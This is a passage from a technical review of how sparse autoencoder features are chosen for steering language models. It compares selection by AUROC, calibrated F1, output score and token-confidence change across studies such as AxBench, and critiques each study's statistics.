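where $H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability $p$. If both groups are equally likely, $j_i$ is the average amount of information that seeing whether the feature is active gives about the group. It ranges from 0 to 1. A feature that is active 40% of the time with the concept and 10% without it scores 0.09, and one that is active 30% of the time and never without the concept scores 0.17. The difference in frequency is 30 points for both, but the second feature's activity is conclusive evidence of the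 concept. Morise goes on to build steering directions from this divergence.

The measures can disagree completely about A and B:

| Measure | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in mean activation | 4 | 2 |
| AUROC | 0.64 | 0.998 |
| Best F1, with half the texts having the concept | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Difference in frequency | about 0 | about 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | about 0 | about 0 |

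Flagging every text would give an F1 of 0.67, so A is nearly useless by that measure. The frequency measures fail to identify even B, because both features are active on almost every text. Real SAE features are inactive most of the time, so the example is artificial in this respect.

These scores also depend on which texts are chosen to represent the absence of the concept. When Claude Opus 5 searched for a cat feature in the experiment by Tan and colleagues, it found one with an activation of 33 on sentences about cats. The feature would have looked excellent against random text, but it also reached 44 on "Copycat killer" and 25 on "Catalytic converter" because it was responding to the letters "cat".

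### AxBench's test of selection by AUROC

Wu and colleagues tested directly whether features that separate texts better also steer better. The competing methods could learn from 144 labelled examples per concept, so they gave the SAE method the same examples. They took each feature's maximum activation on every example, calculated its AUROC and chose the feature with the highest value. They then measured detection on about 72 new texts per concept, some of which used a word related to the concept in a different sense. The steering scores are out of 2:

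| | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (AUROC), feature chosen by label | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 | 0.695 |
| Detection (AUROC), feature chosen by AUROC | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 | 0.917 |
| Steering, feature chosen by label | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| Steering, feature chosen by AUROC | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.157 |

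Selecting features by AUROC greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. In concept-by-concept comparisons, the features chosen by AUROC won 48.8% of the time, counting ties as half a win, so the two methods were practically equal. This weakens the argument that poor labels were the main reason for the low SAE scores, because AUROC selection ignores a feature's label and picks the feature that best detects the concept the judge will rate. If poor labels had caused good steering features to be overlooked, AUROC selection should have found some of them.

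However, the labelled examples with the concept differed from those without it in other ways. GPT-4o mini wrote only the examples with the concept, and these came from one genre, such as code, while the others came from all genres. A feature could therefore get a high AUROC by responding to GPT-4o mini's style or to code in general. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.914 on the test texts. Wu and colleagues attribute this to statistical biases in generated text. Style can't explain the whole result, because GPT-4o mini also wrote the difficult test texts without the concept. But some of the 2,000 selected features may have had little to do with their concepts.

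The gap between detection and steering also appears with methods other than SAEs. A linear classifier trained on the model's activations had an average AUROC of 0.940, but its weights scored only 0.098 when used as a steering direction. Difference in means had almost the same AUROC, 0.942, and scored 0.239 for steering.

### Features chosen by AI agents

Tan and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked ten AI agents to find the best feature for each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or earnings reports, in a Gemma Scope SAE with 131,072 features. The agents could write test texts and see which features were active, but could not steer the model. The researchers compared the agents' choices with reference features from Neuronpedia.

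The separation score is AUROC rescaled to run from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect separation. For steering, a model judge rated how strongly the concept appeared in the text. The steering score, also out of 100, is the improvement over both unsteered text and text steered in a random direction. Among the agents, Kimi K3 chose the features with the best separation. They scored 92.9 for separation and 30.3 for steering. The reference features scored 6 points higher for separation, at 98.9, but 27.5 points higher for steering, at 57.8.

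The comparison somewhat favours the reference features, because some of them came from Neuronpedia's public steering presets and were already known to steer well. Tan and colleagues also adjusted the strength for the agents' features on five prompts to limit broken text, but kept a fixed strength for the reference features. Agents with higher separation scores still generally had higher steering scores, with a rank correlation of about 0.73.

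The Portuguese task shows how little peak activation can matter. The rank score in this table compares how high a feature stands among all features active on Portuguese text, with the reference feature at 100:

| Feature chosen by | Rank score | AUROC | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (also chosen by Kimi K3) | 100 | 1.00 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 1.00 | 88.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8 | 0.96 | 84.4 |
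| Claude Opus 5 | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0 |

Sol's feature was much less active than the reference feature and ranked about 49 times further down on average, yet it separated the texts perfectly and steered at least as well. Opus 5's feature failed at steering, but it was also a poor detector, more active on an English sentence than on its Portuguese translation. AUROC would therefore have been a good guide in this task, and the gap must come mainly from other concepts.

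The steering score does not penalize degenerate text. For the concept of real estate listings, Kimi K3 accepted a feature that also responded to some other advertisements, while two other agents rejected it and chose a more selective one. Steering with the less selective feature expressed the concept more strongly, but 52.5% of the resulting texts were degenerate, compared with 32.5% for the more selective feature.

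### Selection by F1 on Stack Exchange posts

The main evidence in favour of class separation comes from Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026). They used posts from 11 forums on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". Instead of looking for the best feature for a given concept, they scored all combinations of features and tags and kept only the best matches:

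1. For each post, they calculated the share of tokens on which a feature was active.
2. They treated the feature as predicting a tag if this share exceeded a threshold, and tried thresholds from 5% to 95%.
3. They scored the predictions with a calibrated version of F1 and kept the best threshold.
4. They dropped tags that appeared on fewer than 50 posts.
5. They dropped features with an output score below 0.001.
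6. They kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs for each forum.

The calibrated F1 makes common and rare tags comparable by calculating what F1 would be if every tag appeared on the same share $\pi_0$ of posts. If TPR is the share of posts with the tag that the feature flags, and FPR the share of posts without it that the feature wrongly flags, then

$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,\text{TPR}}{1 + \text{TPR} + \frac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0}\,\text{FPR}}$$

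Jørgensen and Hansen set $\pi_0$ to 0.001, which makes false alarms extremely costly. The effect is clear if we compare a sensitive feature with a strict one:

| | Posts with the tag flagged | Posts without it flagged | $F_1^c$ at $\pi_0 = 0.5$ | $F_1^c$ at $\pi_0 = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive feature | 95% | 2% | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Strict feature | 50% | 0.05% | 0.67 | 0.50 |

They think the low value worked so well because users often leave out tags for secondary topics. A post about applying for a PhD may mention Europe without being tagged "Europe". Penalising false alarms raises the threshold, so a feature counts as predicting a topic only in posts where it is active often enough for the topic to be a main one. Calibration may not be essential, though. Ordinary F1 also seemed to work well in a later run, perhaps because they had by then raised the minimum number of posts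 per tag from 20 to 50.

Scores for steering Gemma 2 9B with the selected features varied between forums. On several forums, steering was about as good as AxBench's LoRA result (0.602 at layer 20 and 0.580 at layer 31), though still worse than prompting. The settings were tuned by hand on seven forums at layer 32, so the other four forums and layer 17 are a fairer test, and the researchers report broadly similar effects there.

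The output score in step 5 estimates how a feature affects the model's predictions, so it measures more than activations. When Jørgensen and Hansen left it out, performance fell only modestly. They call this surprising because a feature that correlates with a topic can't necessarily produce it.

The sample texts suggest that steering reduced fluency. The judge gave a fluency score of 1 out of 2 to all seven randomly selected examples, which used steering strengths chosen to produce a visible effect.

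### Why the two results differ

Choosing a separate steering strength for each feature cannot explain the gap, because Wu and colleagues also chose a strength for each concept in AxBench, contrary to Jørgensen and Hansen's description. Separate strengths do matter, though. For the features that Khan and colleagues tested at layer 20 of the smaller Gemma 2 model, the lowest strength that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points ranged from 2 to 10.

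Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with a control group of 100 randomly chosen features, using the original Neuronpedia labels as the target concepts, and got results largely consistent with AxBench's. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the choice of features and concepts, rather than from their finer search for the best strength, their use of clamping or any differences in judging.

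Simpler labels explain part of the improvement, since prompting also improved with them. To separate the effect of the labels from that of the selection, Jørgensen and Hansen gave the selected features back their original Neuronpedia labels. These features still steered better than random ones, even without the output score. The selection therefore found features that were better in some way, or at least had more accurate original labels.

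The largest difference is probably that Jørgensen and Hansen could drop concepts. Wu and colleagues had to steer toward all 500 randomly sampled concepts per layer, even if the SAE had no good feature for some of them, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept 50 pairs per forum out of a very large number of combinations. Suppose that one concept in ten has a feature that scores 1.2 and the rest average 0.05. A random sample would average 0.165, which is AxBench's result, while someone who kept only the best tenth would report 1.2. Both results would be correct, but the first measures how well an SAE steers toward a concept someone asks for, and the second measures how well its best features steer. Requiring at least 50 posts per tag may add to the effect because, as Jørgensen and Hansen point out, it favours popular topics, which SAEs are more likely to have learned as features.

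The comparison with LoRA is also weaker than it looks, because the LoRA scores come from AxBench's concepts rather than the simpler Stack Exchange topics. Prompting scored higher on the simpler topics, so LoRA might too. Training LoRA and a difference-in-means direction on the Stack Exchange topics would test this directly.

Two differences between the scores may also matter. First, Wu and colleagues used the maximum activation, so a feature that responds to a single word can score perfectly. Jørgensen and Hansen's lowest threshold required a feature to be active on more than 5% of a post's tokens, several times the rate that Duan found for typical features. Features that stay active throughout a text may suit steering at every token better than word detectors do. This would fit Arad and colleagues' finding that features active mainly on the words in their own logit-lens lists are relatively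 ineffective for steering, even when they look relevant. Second, the scores differ in how heavily they penalize false alarms. AxBench had only 72 examples without the concept, too few to distinguish a feature that is wrong once in 100 texts from one that is wrong once in 1,000. No one has compared the maximum with the share of active tokens, or AUROC with the calibrated F1, on the same concepts.

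The success with Gemma has not carried over to other models so far. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with features from Llama Scope. If they used the same steering strengths as for Gemma, these may have been far too high for Llama's shorter vectors.

### Comparisons between rankings, with fluency

*Neighbor integrated feature selection*, a method from August 2026, started from a comparison of four existing rankings. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested the difference in mean activation, the difference in frequency, a combination that keeps only features that stand out on both, and the mutual information between a feature's activation and the model's behaviour. They steered with many features at once in three models. For making text express a chosen sentiment, the success rates in percent were as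 follows, with a fluency score calculated from short word sequences in brackets:

| Ranking | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.2 (4.43) | 38.5 (4.65) | not reported |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.7 (3.98) | 46.9 (4.44) | 60.8 (4.07) |
| Difference in frequency | 47.4 (4.17) | 47.6 (4.46) | 59.2 (4.26) |
| Both differences | 45.1 (4.21) | 50.0 (4.51) | 56.7 (4.27) |
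| Mutual information | 65.6 (4.26) | 44.4 (4.45) | 67.2 (4.19) |

Ranking features by mutual information gave the highest success rate in two of the three models and the lowest in the third. In Llama 2, it also preserved fluency best of the four rankings, so its higher success rate there did not come from stronger steering that degraded the text. Ranking by the difference in mean activation lowered fluency the most in all three models, though only slightly in Gemma 2.

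Liu and colleagues then tested whether the top-ranked features were the best ones for steering. As the number of features increased from 100 to 1,500, success rose quickly and then levelled off or fell, which suggests that many of the lower-ranked features contributed nothing or did harm. They also kept the top 50 features and replaced the next 50 with random features from ranks 50 to 150. Some of the 32 random sets did better than the original top 100. This shows that the exact order in that range is a poor guide, but the best of 32 sets will often beat a single set by luck. A stronger test would be to steer with the winning sets on new prompts.

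They attribute this to feature splitting, in which an SAE spreads one concept over several similar features. Some of these features may be much more active than others and so rank higher, even though all steer about equally well. The method therefore starts with high-ranked features and adds those from a larger pool whose decoder directions are most similar to theirs. It gives less weight to added features that are less similar.

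In Llama 2 and Gemma 2, this improved the average success rate in all 24 combinations of model, ranking and task, and 17 of the improvements were statistically significant at a lenient threshold ($p < 0.1$). Most gains were small. The largest was in reducing toxic language with Llama 2, where success rose from 80.8% to 85.3% using the difference in mean activation. Fluency changed by less than 0.1. In a further test on Gemma 2, adding similar features to the core gave 70.2%, while adding random features from the same pool gave 67.0%, so similarity itself seems to help.

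The method still depends on the initial ranking. For toxic language in Gemma 2, the five features with the greatest difference in mean activation included ones labelled strong anger and sexual vulgarity, but also art and design, relationships and medical test results. The closest neighbour of the relationships feature was labelled women's health issues in the workplace. Either these labels are wrong or the ranking picked up other differences between toxic and ordinary text.

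The steering-grid experiments by Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen allow a small comparison between choosing features for contrast and choosing them for activation alone. They chose their three philosophical features for contrast, while the five unrelated control groups consisted of features with an average activation of at least 1 but little contrast. Steering with any of the control groups broke more answers than steering with the contrasting features. But the contrasting features were not better on every measure, since word variety was higher with three of the five control groups.

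Khan and colleagues chose 100 features by frequency contrast and a check of their effect on the output. In the smaller Gemma model, 88 of these features could each raise the refusal rate by 10 points. They did not steer with randomly chosen features or random directions, so it is unclear how much the selection contributed. At layer 20, they removed about 24% of the results as degenerate before calculating refusal rates, which means a feature could count as successful even if it often produced degenerate text.

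### Why activations can mislead about steering

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (October 2026) gives a mathematical reason why such rankings can fail. It starts from the fact that ordinary texts show only how the output changes along the directions in which activations naturally vary. Steering along a single decoder direction can move the activation vector to a point that no ordinary text produces.

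In a simple example from the paper, two coordinates are always equal in ordinary text, but the output depends only on the second. A plot of the output against the first coordinate shows a perfect linear relationship with a slope of 1, yet changing the first coordinate alone doesn't affect the output. No ranking based on activations and outputs could reveal this, because a model in which only the first coordinate mattered would produce exactly the same data. The same problem can occur with split features that tend to be active together.

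The missing information is in the model's gradients. For a small push along $d_i$, the average effect per unit of strength is

$$\alpha_i = \mathbb{E}\left[d_i \cdot \nabla F(x)\right]$$

where $F$ is the output of interest, here the log-probability of the correct answer to a prompt. *Feature Discovery Scores* calls this the attribution of the intervention. One backward pass through the model per prompt is enough to compute it for every feature.

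The experiments covered GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on 11 tasks, such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. A statistical importance method selected features from their activations, and a regression then predicted how much the output would change for a given change in a feature. The actual attribution was typically only 2.8% to 4.6% of the predicted change. When the experimenters set single features to zero, the gradients correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less probable in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the regression.

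These last figures make activation scores in general look weaker than they are. The regression used only the last token of the prompt, so it predicted no change for features that were never active there, and the experimenters counted all these predictions as wrong. Regressions that used the average over all positions avoided most of this problem but still overestimated the effects.

The experiment closest to practical feature selection compared sets of up to ten features per task. In every combination of model and task, removing the features with the largest attributions changed the answers more than removing those chosen by correlation, rank tests or regression coefficients. A two-group rank test orders features in much the same way as AUROC, so this is indirect evidence against selection by AUROC. The difference in mean activation, however, matched or beat attribution in a minority of the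 combinations. The statistical importance method beat attribution on average in one of the four models, Gemma 2 2B.

Attribution is reliable only for fairly small pushes. It predicted the direction of the effect for nearly all features when the push equalled the feature's maximum activation, but at five times that maximum, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most features. Visible steering often requires a strength between these two values. The experimenters measured only the probability of a fixed answer and generated no text, so they could not check whether a feature with a large attribution makes the model repeat itself.

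## Choosing features by their effect on the output

Activations show what a feature responds to. To find out how it affects the output, one can amplify it for a single step and measure how the model's next-token probabilities change. This takes one or two runs of the model per feature, instead of hundreds of steered answers. A gradient predicts the effect of a small change, whereas this test can amplify the feature as strongly as actual steering does, or more. The best-known version is the output score of Arad and colleagues, who reported that it made SAE steering two to three times better, though their own data support a smaller gain.

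### The input score and the output score

Both scores start from the feature's logit-lens list, the 20 tokens its decoder direction points to, written $\ell$. The input score measures how far the feature responds to these same tokens:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

To obtain $T$ for each feature, Arad and colleagues took 20 to 100 sentences from Neuronpedia in which the feature was strongly active, and noted the token with the highest activation in each sentence. If 82 of 100 such tokens are on the list, the input score is 0.82.

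The output score measures whether amplifying the feature makes the model likely to write the listed tokens. The calculation has five steps:

1. Give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience,", which could continue in many ways.
2. Raise the feature with a steering factor of 10, which adds ten times the largest activation of any feature on the prompt.
3. Run the model once and read off the probability of every possible next token.
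4. Find the listed token that now ranks highest. If its rank is $r$, its probability $p$ and the size of the vocabulary $|V|$, calculate $P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$.
5. Subtract the same quantity for the unsteered model:

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

After a neutral prompt, the listed tokens usually have almost no probability to begin with, so one can skip the subtraction and save a run. The rank also barely affects the score. At most 100 tokens can have a probability of 0.01 or more, so any such token is among the top 100 of the roughly 256,000 in Gemma 2's vocabulary, and the factor in brackets is at least 0.9996. The output score is therefore nearly equal to the probability of the most likely listed token. The "hair" feature described earlier scored 0.808, and the "primary" feature, which made the model write "school", scored 0.000005.

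Computing one score takes about six seconds on a single graphics card. At that rate, scoring every feature would take 27 hours for an SAE with 16,384 features and about nine days for one with 131,072. For a large SAE, it therefore makes sense to narrow down the candidates by label or activation first.

A low score can mean that the feature has little influence on the output or, as with the token count, that it affects the output through words not on its list.

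### How the scores vary with depth

Arad and colleagues calculated both scores for 100 random features in every layer, for a total of 2,600 features in the smaller Gemma 2 model and 4,200 in the larger one. In the first half of the network, features typically had high input scores but output scores near zero. In the last third, input scores were near zero and output scores were much higher. In the layers between, both scores were low. They conclude that early features mainly detect patterns in the input, while late features mainly promote particular tokens.

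Part of this pattern probably comes from how the output score works. The logit lens skips all the layers after the feature, so its list predicts the feature's effect better when few layers remain. An early feature may have a strong effect that the list doesn't predict. The score is therefore more reliable for comparing features in the same layer than for comparing layers.

Few features scored high on both measures, and those that did often steered badly. A feature in layer 3 whose list begins with forms of "have" (input score 0.91, output score 0.13) produced "I believe the answer been found so far". One in layer 13 for "enter" (input score 0.78, output score 0.39) filled a sentence with "into". As with the "contact" feature that produced "lenses", the model wrote words that tend to follow the word the feature detects. Because "been" and "into" are also on the features' lists, they count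 as successes in the output score.

Features with a high output score and a low input score produced words that had, on average, a negative association with the first word on the list. Arad and colleagues explain that the model was usually writing that first word, which rarely follows itself in ordinary text. They suggest that features with high scores on both measures may be less suitable for steering. Their AxBench test used only the output score, so a natural next step would be to require a low input score as well.

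### Filtering random features

To test the output score, Arad and colleagues steered with the same random features on 50 neutral openings, such as "She saw a", and counted the listed tokens in the 20 tokens that followed. They then removed the features with low output scores and averaged the counts again:

| Features kept | Listed tokens per text |
|---|---|
| All | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 (about 40% of features) | about 0.4 more |
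| Output score of at least 0.9 | 1.1 to 1.4 |
| All features in later layers | about 0.8 |
| Highest-scoring features in later layers | 1.1 to 1.4 |

Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Some of the gain comes from depth, since keeping only features from the later layers (from layer 16 of 26 in the smaller model and layer 24 of 42 in the larger one) brought the average about a third of the way to the best result. The filter also helped within those layers, so it does more than pick late features.

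However, the test partly repeats the selection rule, because both use the same list of 20 tokens. If a feature has an output score of 0.9, amplifying it has already made the model 90% likely to write a particular listed token, so such tokens are to be expected in the steered texts. The selection rule's prompt, "In my experience," is also one of the test's 50 openings.

The test still provides some new information because it covers 49 other openings and 20 tokens instead of one. It also usually uses weaker steering, since a factor of 10 would break many texts. The results show that a feature's effect on one token after one prompt predicts well how often it promotes its listed tokens elsewhere. They don't show whether the text is about the concept in the feature's label or whether it is good.

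### How large the gain on AxBench is

AxBench is a more independent test, because its judge compares the text with the feature's label and also rates fluency and relevance. Arad and colleagues repeated it on the instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, leaving out concepts whose feature had an output score below a threshold:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Published by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
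| Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Output score of at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Best result relative to the published score | 2.9 times | 3.4 times |
| Best result relative to no filter | 1.9 times | 1.2 times |

The claim of a two- to threefold improvement compares against the published scores. But the unfiltered runs already scored 1.5 times the published figure at layer 20 and 2.8 times at layer 31. That difference must come from changes in the test, such as the judge and the order of averaging, and not from the filter. The instructions also differed. Arad and colleagues used Alpaca-Eval only for code concepts and took the instructions for text and mathematics from Dolly and GSM8K. The fair comparison is with their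 own unfiltered runs. The filter nearly doubled the score of those runs at layer 20 and raised it by about a fifth at layer 31.

Even these gains don't show that steering improved for any given concept, because concepts without a good feature could drop out, as in Jørgensen and Hansen's selection. AxBench assigns one feature to each concept, so removing a feature removes its concept from the average, whereas the published scores for prompting, LoRA and ReFT-r1 include all 500 concepts per layer. Some of the dropped concepts may have been vague or mislabelled, so that the other methods also do poorly on them.

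Arad and colleagues don't report how many concepts remained at each threshold. At layer 20, which is in the first half of the network, a threshold of 0.1 may have left few. A small number would explain why the score there fell from 0.373 to 0.338 before jumping to 0.546, since averages over small groups vary a lot. If a tenth of the concepts had remained, the others would have averaged about 0.26, so the filter would have removed many features that steered to some extent.

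The way they chose steering strengths may exaggerate the gain further. They again used the ratio of listed tokens to perplexity rather than the judge's ratings. This ratio gives little guidance for features that rarely produce their listed tokens, so some features with low output scores may have scored badly only because their steering strength was wrong.

These problems also affect the comparison with other methods. Arad and colleagues report that filtered SAE features beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31 (0.470 against 0.401) and reached 90.7% of the best method's score at layer 20. The 90.7% matches the ratio to LoRA's score of 0.602, but ReFT-r1 scored higher (0.630), and the ratio to its score would be 87%. At both layers, they compare SAE scores from their own judge and a reduced set of concepts with published scores for all concepts. If filtering had improved the published SAE scores by the same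 factors as their own, the results would be about 0.36 at layer 20 and 0.17 at layer 31, slightly better than difference in means (0.322 and 0.158) and well below ReFT-r1.

Two experiments would settle much of this. One is to score the other methods on only the concepts that pass the filter. The other is to find several candidate features for each concept and steer with the one that has the highest output score, so that no concept drops out. Jørgensen and Hansen's selection is closer to the second design, and leaving out the output score lowered performance only modestly in their tests. But their threshold was only 0.001, so a stricter one might have had a larger effect.

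The filter is still useful, because a user who learns in six seconds that a feature is unlikely to work can try another or write a prompt instead.

### Change in token confidence

The output score depends on the logit lens being right. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, proposed a measure that doesn't need a token list. It compares how sure the model is of its next token with and without the feature amplified. If $p_{(1)}, \dots, p_{(k)}$ are the $k$ highest next-token probabilities, then

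$$C_k(p) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln p_{(i)}, \qquad \Delta C_k = C_k(p_{\text{steered}}) - C_k(p_{\text{unsteered}})$$

They call $\Delta C_k$ the change in token confidence, although a negative value means the model has become more confident. They tried $k$ values of 1, 3, 5 and 10, and got the best results with $k = 1$, which uses only the most probable token. They used the prompt "From my experience," with an amplification factor of 10 and looked for features that caused large changes in either direction.

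Suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.2 before steering. Four hypothetical features show how the two measures differ:

| Effect of amplifying the feature | Output score | Change in token confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A listed token rises to 0.8 | about 0.8 | −1.39 |
| An unlisted token rises to 0.8 | about 0 | −1.39 |
| All tokens become unlikely, with the top one at 0.02 | about 0 | +2.30 |
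| A listed token becomes the most probable, at 0.2 | about 0.2 | 0 |

The change in token confidence can identify useful features that the output score misses because their list is wrong. But it measures only how strongly a feature affects the output, not whether the effect is related to the concept. It can equally pick the "primary" feature, which makes the model very sure of "school", or a feature that merely scrambles the prediction.

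Wang and colleagues tested both measures on 90 SAEs that they had trained themselves, 30 for each of three models. They used 100 features per SAE, automatic descriptions of those features as the target concepts, and AxBench's scoring with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The average scores, out of 2, were:

| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
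| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |
| Gain of token confidence over output score | 41% | 37% | 13% |

Here, selecting features by output score improved steering by 70% to 80% compared with no selection, using the same judge. This is good evidence that the score works on SAEs other than Gemma Scope's, though selecting features this way also drops concepts.

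Wang and colleagues report that their measure beats the output score by 52.5%, but the results in their table give an average gain of only about 30%. The reported figure seems to be a difference in percentage points. Relative to no selection, their measure raised the scores by 146%, 133% and 104%, while the output score raised them by 75%, 70% and 80%, an average gap of about 52.5 points.

Even 30% may be too high. For each SAE, they formed sets of the one to five features with the largest changes in each direction, or the top 1%, 5%, 10% or 20%, then scored these sets and kept the best. The best of many small sets will beat the average partly by luck, because the scores of individual features vary widely. They used sets of the same size for the output score, but if that size worked best for token confidence, the comparison favours their measure. Drawing random sets of the same sizes and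 again keeping the best would show how much of the gain is due to luck.

The advantage was also inconsistent, as the output score did better than token confidence in three of the 15 combinations of model and SAE design. In Gemma 2 9B with a gated SAE, which computes separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, features chosen by output score scored 0.389, compared with 0.143 for those chosen by token confidence.

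Neither kind of selection noticeably lowered the instruction ratings, which mostly stayed between 1.5 and 2. This is some evidence that token confidence doesn't simply favour disruptive features. But the rating only measures whether an answer is on topic, and the strength for each feature had already been chosen using all three ratings.

### Interpretability and steering

Wang and colleagues used the 90 SAEs mainly to test whether more interpretable SAEs also steer better. The SAEs covered five designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to 820 active features per token. To measure interpretability, they showed a language model 15 short passages in which a feature was active and had it write a description of the feature. The model then used this description to predict which of 14 new passages would activate the feature. An SAE's score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over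 100 features per SAE.

Kendall's tau between the rankings of SAEs by interpretability and by steering performance was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). If there are no ties, tau is the share of SAE pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. So the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

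The link is weaker than one might expect, given that AxBench's judge compares the steered text with the feature's description. A feature with a wrong description should score badly even if its effect is strong and useful. Two weaknesses of the interpretability score may have hidden some of the link. First, ten of the 14 test passages are random, so a model that always predicted "inactive" would be right about 71% of the time for a rarely active feature. Second, a description can be accurate but too vague to steer toward, such as "technical or numerical concepts in a variety of contexts".

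The link also varied with sparsity and model. It was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a tau of 0.54 at about 50 active features per token, and absent or slightly negative at 520 and 820. Across models, tau ranged from 0.22 in Gemma 2 2B to 0.46 in Qwen. Each level of sparsity had only 15 SAEs, so the individual figures are uncertain.

After selection by token confidence, tau fell to 0.082, which is not significantly different from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability and steering diverge most among the features that matter for control. This test is weak evidence for that conclusion because it still used the average interpretability of all 100 features, not that of the few selected ones. The new steering scores also rested on fewer features, and the added noise alone would weaken any correlation. In the preprint, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had reported a slightly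 negative value, −0.069, but for the percentage improvement from selection. That measure tends to understate the link because an SAE that steers well from the start has less room for a large percentage improvement.

A more direct test was to steer with only the 10% most interpretable features of each SAE. Compared with using all the features, the average steering score fell by 35% in Gemma 2 2B and 19% in Gemma 2 9B, and rose by 10% in Qwen. Plots of individual features showed both strong and weak steering at almost every level of interpretability. A high interpretability score is therefore a poor reason to expect a feature to steer well.

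### Predicting the necessary strength from the weights

The output score and the change in token confidence require running the model with each feature amplified. Khan and colleagues tested whether they could estimate how much steering a feature needs from the SAE's weights alone. They defined the strength needed as the lowest of eight tested values, from 0.25 to 20, that raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts.

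Their two geometric predictors are computed from the decoder directions. One is the highest cosine similarity between a feature's direction and any other direction. The other, which they call neighbour density, is the average cosine similarity with the 50 nearest directions. Features in crowded regions generally needed less steering strength. If the overlapping neighbours also promote refusal, their effects add up.

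In the table, a negative rank correlation means that features with higher neighbour density needed less strength. AUROC shows how well the geometry separated features that needed a strength of 3 or less from those that needed more, leaving out features that never reached the target:

| Model | Layer (depth) | Correlation, responding features | Correlation, all features | AUROC | Never reached the target |
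|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 (77%) | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.61 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B, larger SAE | 20 (77%) | −0.44 | −0.39 | 0.69 | 11% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22 (85%) | −0.51 | −0.22 | 0.74 | 27% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24 (92%) | −0.13 | −0.15 | not reported | not reported |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 (48%) | −0.55 | −0.52 | 0.82 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36 (86%) | −0.33 | −0.26 | 0.72 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 (47%) | −0.19 | −0.19 | 0.65 | 0% |
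| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 (72%) | −0.22 | −0.22 | not reported | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 18 (50%) | 0.01 | +0.28 | not reported | 13% |

Using a feature's highest cosine similarity with any one neighbour gave broadly similar results. The prediction worked best in the middle of the larger Gemma model. At layer 22 of the smaller Gemma model, the correlation looks strong only when excluding the 27% of features that never reached the target, which a user could not identify beforehand. In Qwen3, crowded features were more likely to fail, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

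Geometry also ranked the features only roughly and did not predict a usable strength for each one. A regression on the two geometric measures and a measure of joint activation explained at most 7% of the variation in the strength needed. That strength varied little; at layer 20 of the smaller Gemma model, 87 of the 88 responding features needed a strength of 2, 3 or 5. Starting every feature at 3 and moving up or down one step would have found nearly all of these values without geometry.

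A short steering test predicted the strength needed no better than neighbour density did. With the larger SAE at layer 20, the change in refusals at a strength of 1 had a correlation of −0.34 with the strength needed, compared with −0.44 for neighbour density. Steering at such a low strength may change too few answers to distinguish the features.

More features failed to reach the target in deep layers of both Gemma models, but features that failed could still affect the output. At layer 36 of the larger model, where 46% failed, steering in the opposite direction substantially reduced refusals, and Khan and colleagues conclude that these features need higher strengths than those tested. At layer 24 of the smaller model, the text broke down instead. They attribute this to a larger activation scale, about 188 compared with 75 at layer 22, which made steering about 2.5 times as strong at every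 setting in their range.

Some apparent failures may also come from counting refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". This search found only 57.5% of the refusals that an independent judge identified in 160 answers. At a steering strength of 20, the search agreed with the judge on only half the answers, partly because broken text rarely contains a standard refusal phrase.

The study covered only refusal, and only features that had already passed a check of their effect on the output. For that check, Khan and colleagues summed the absolute changes in all next-token probabilities and required a total of at least 0.01. This test is lenient. A shift of half a percentage point of probability from some tokens to others is enough to pass, and all 300 candidates in Llama did.

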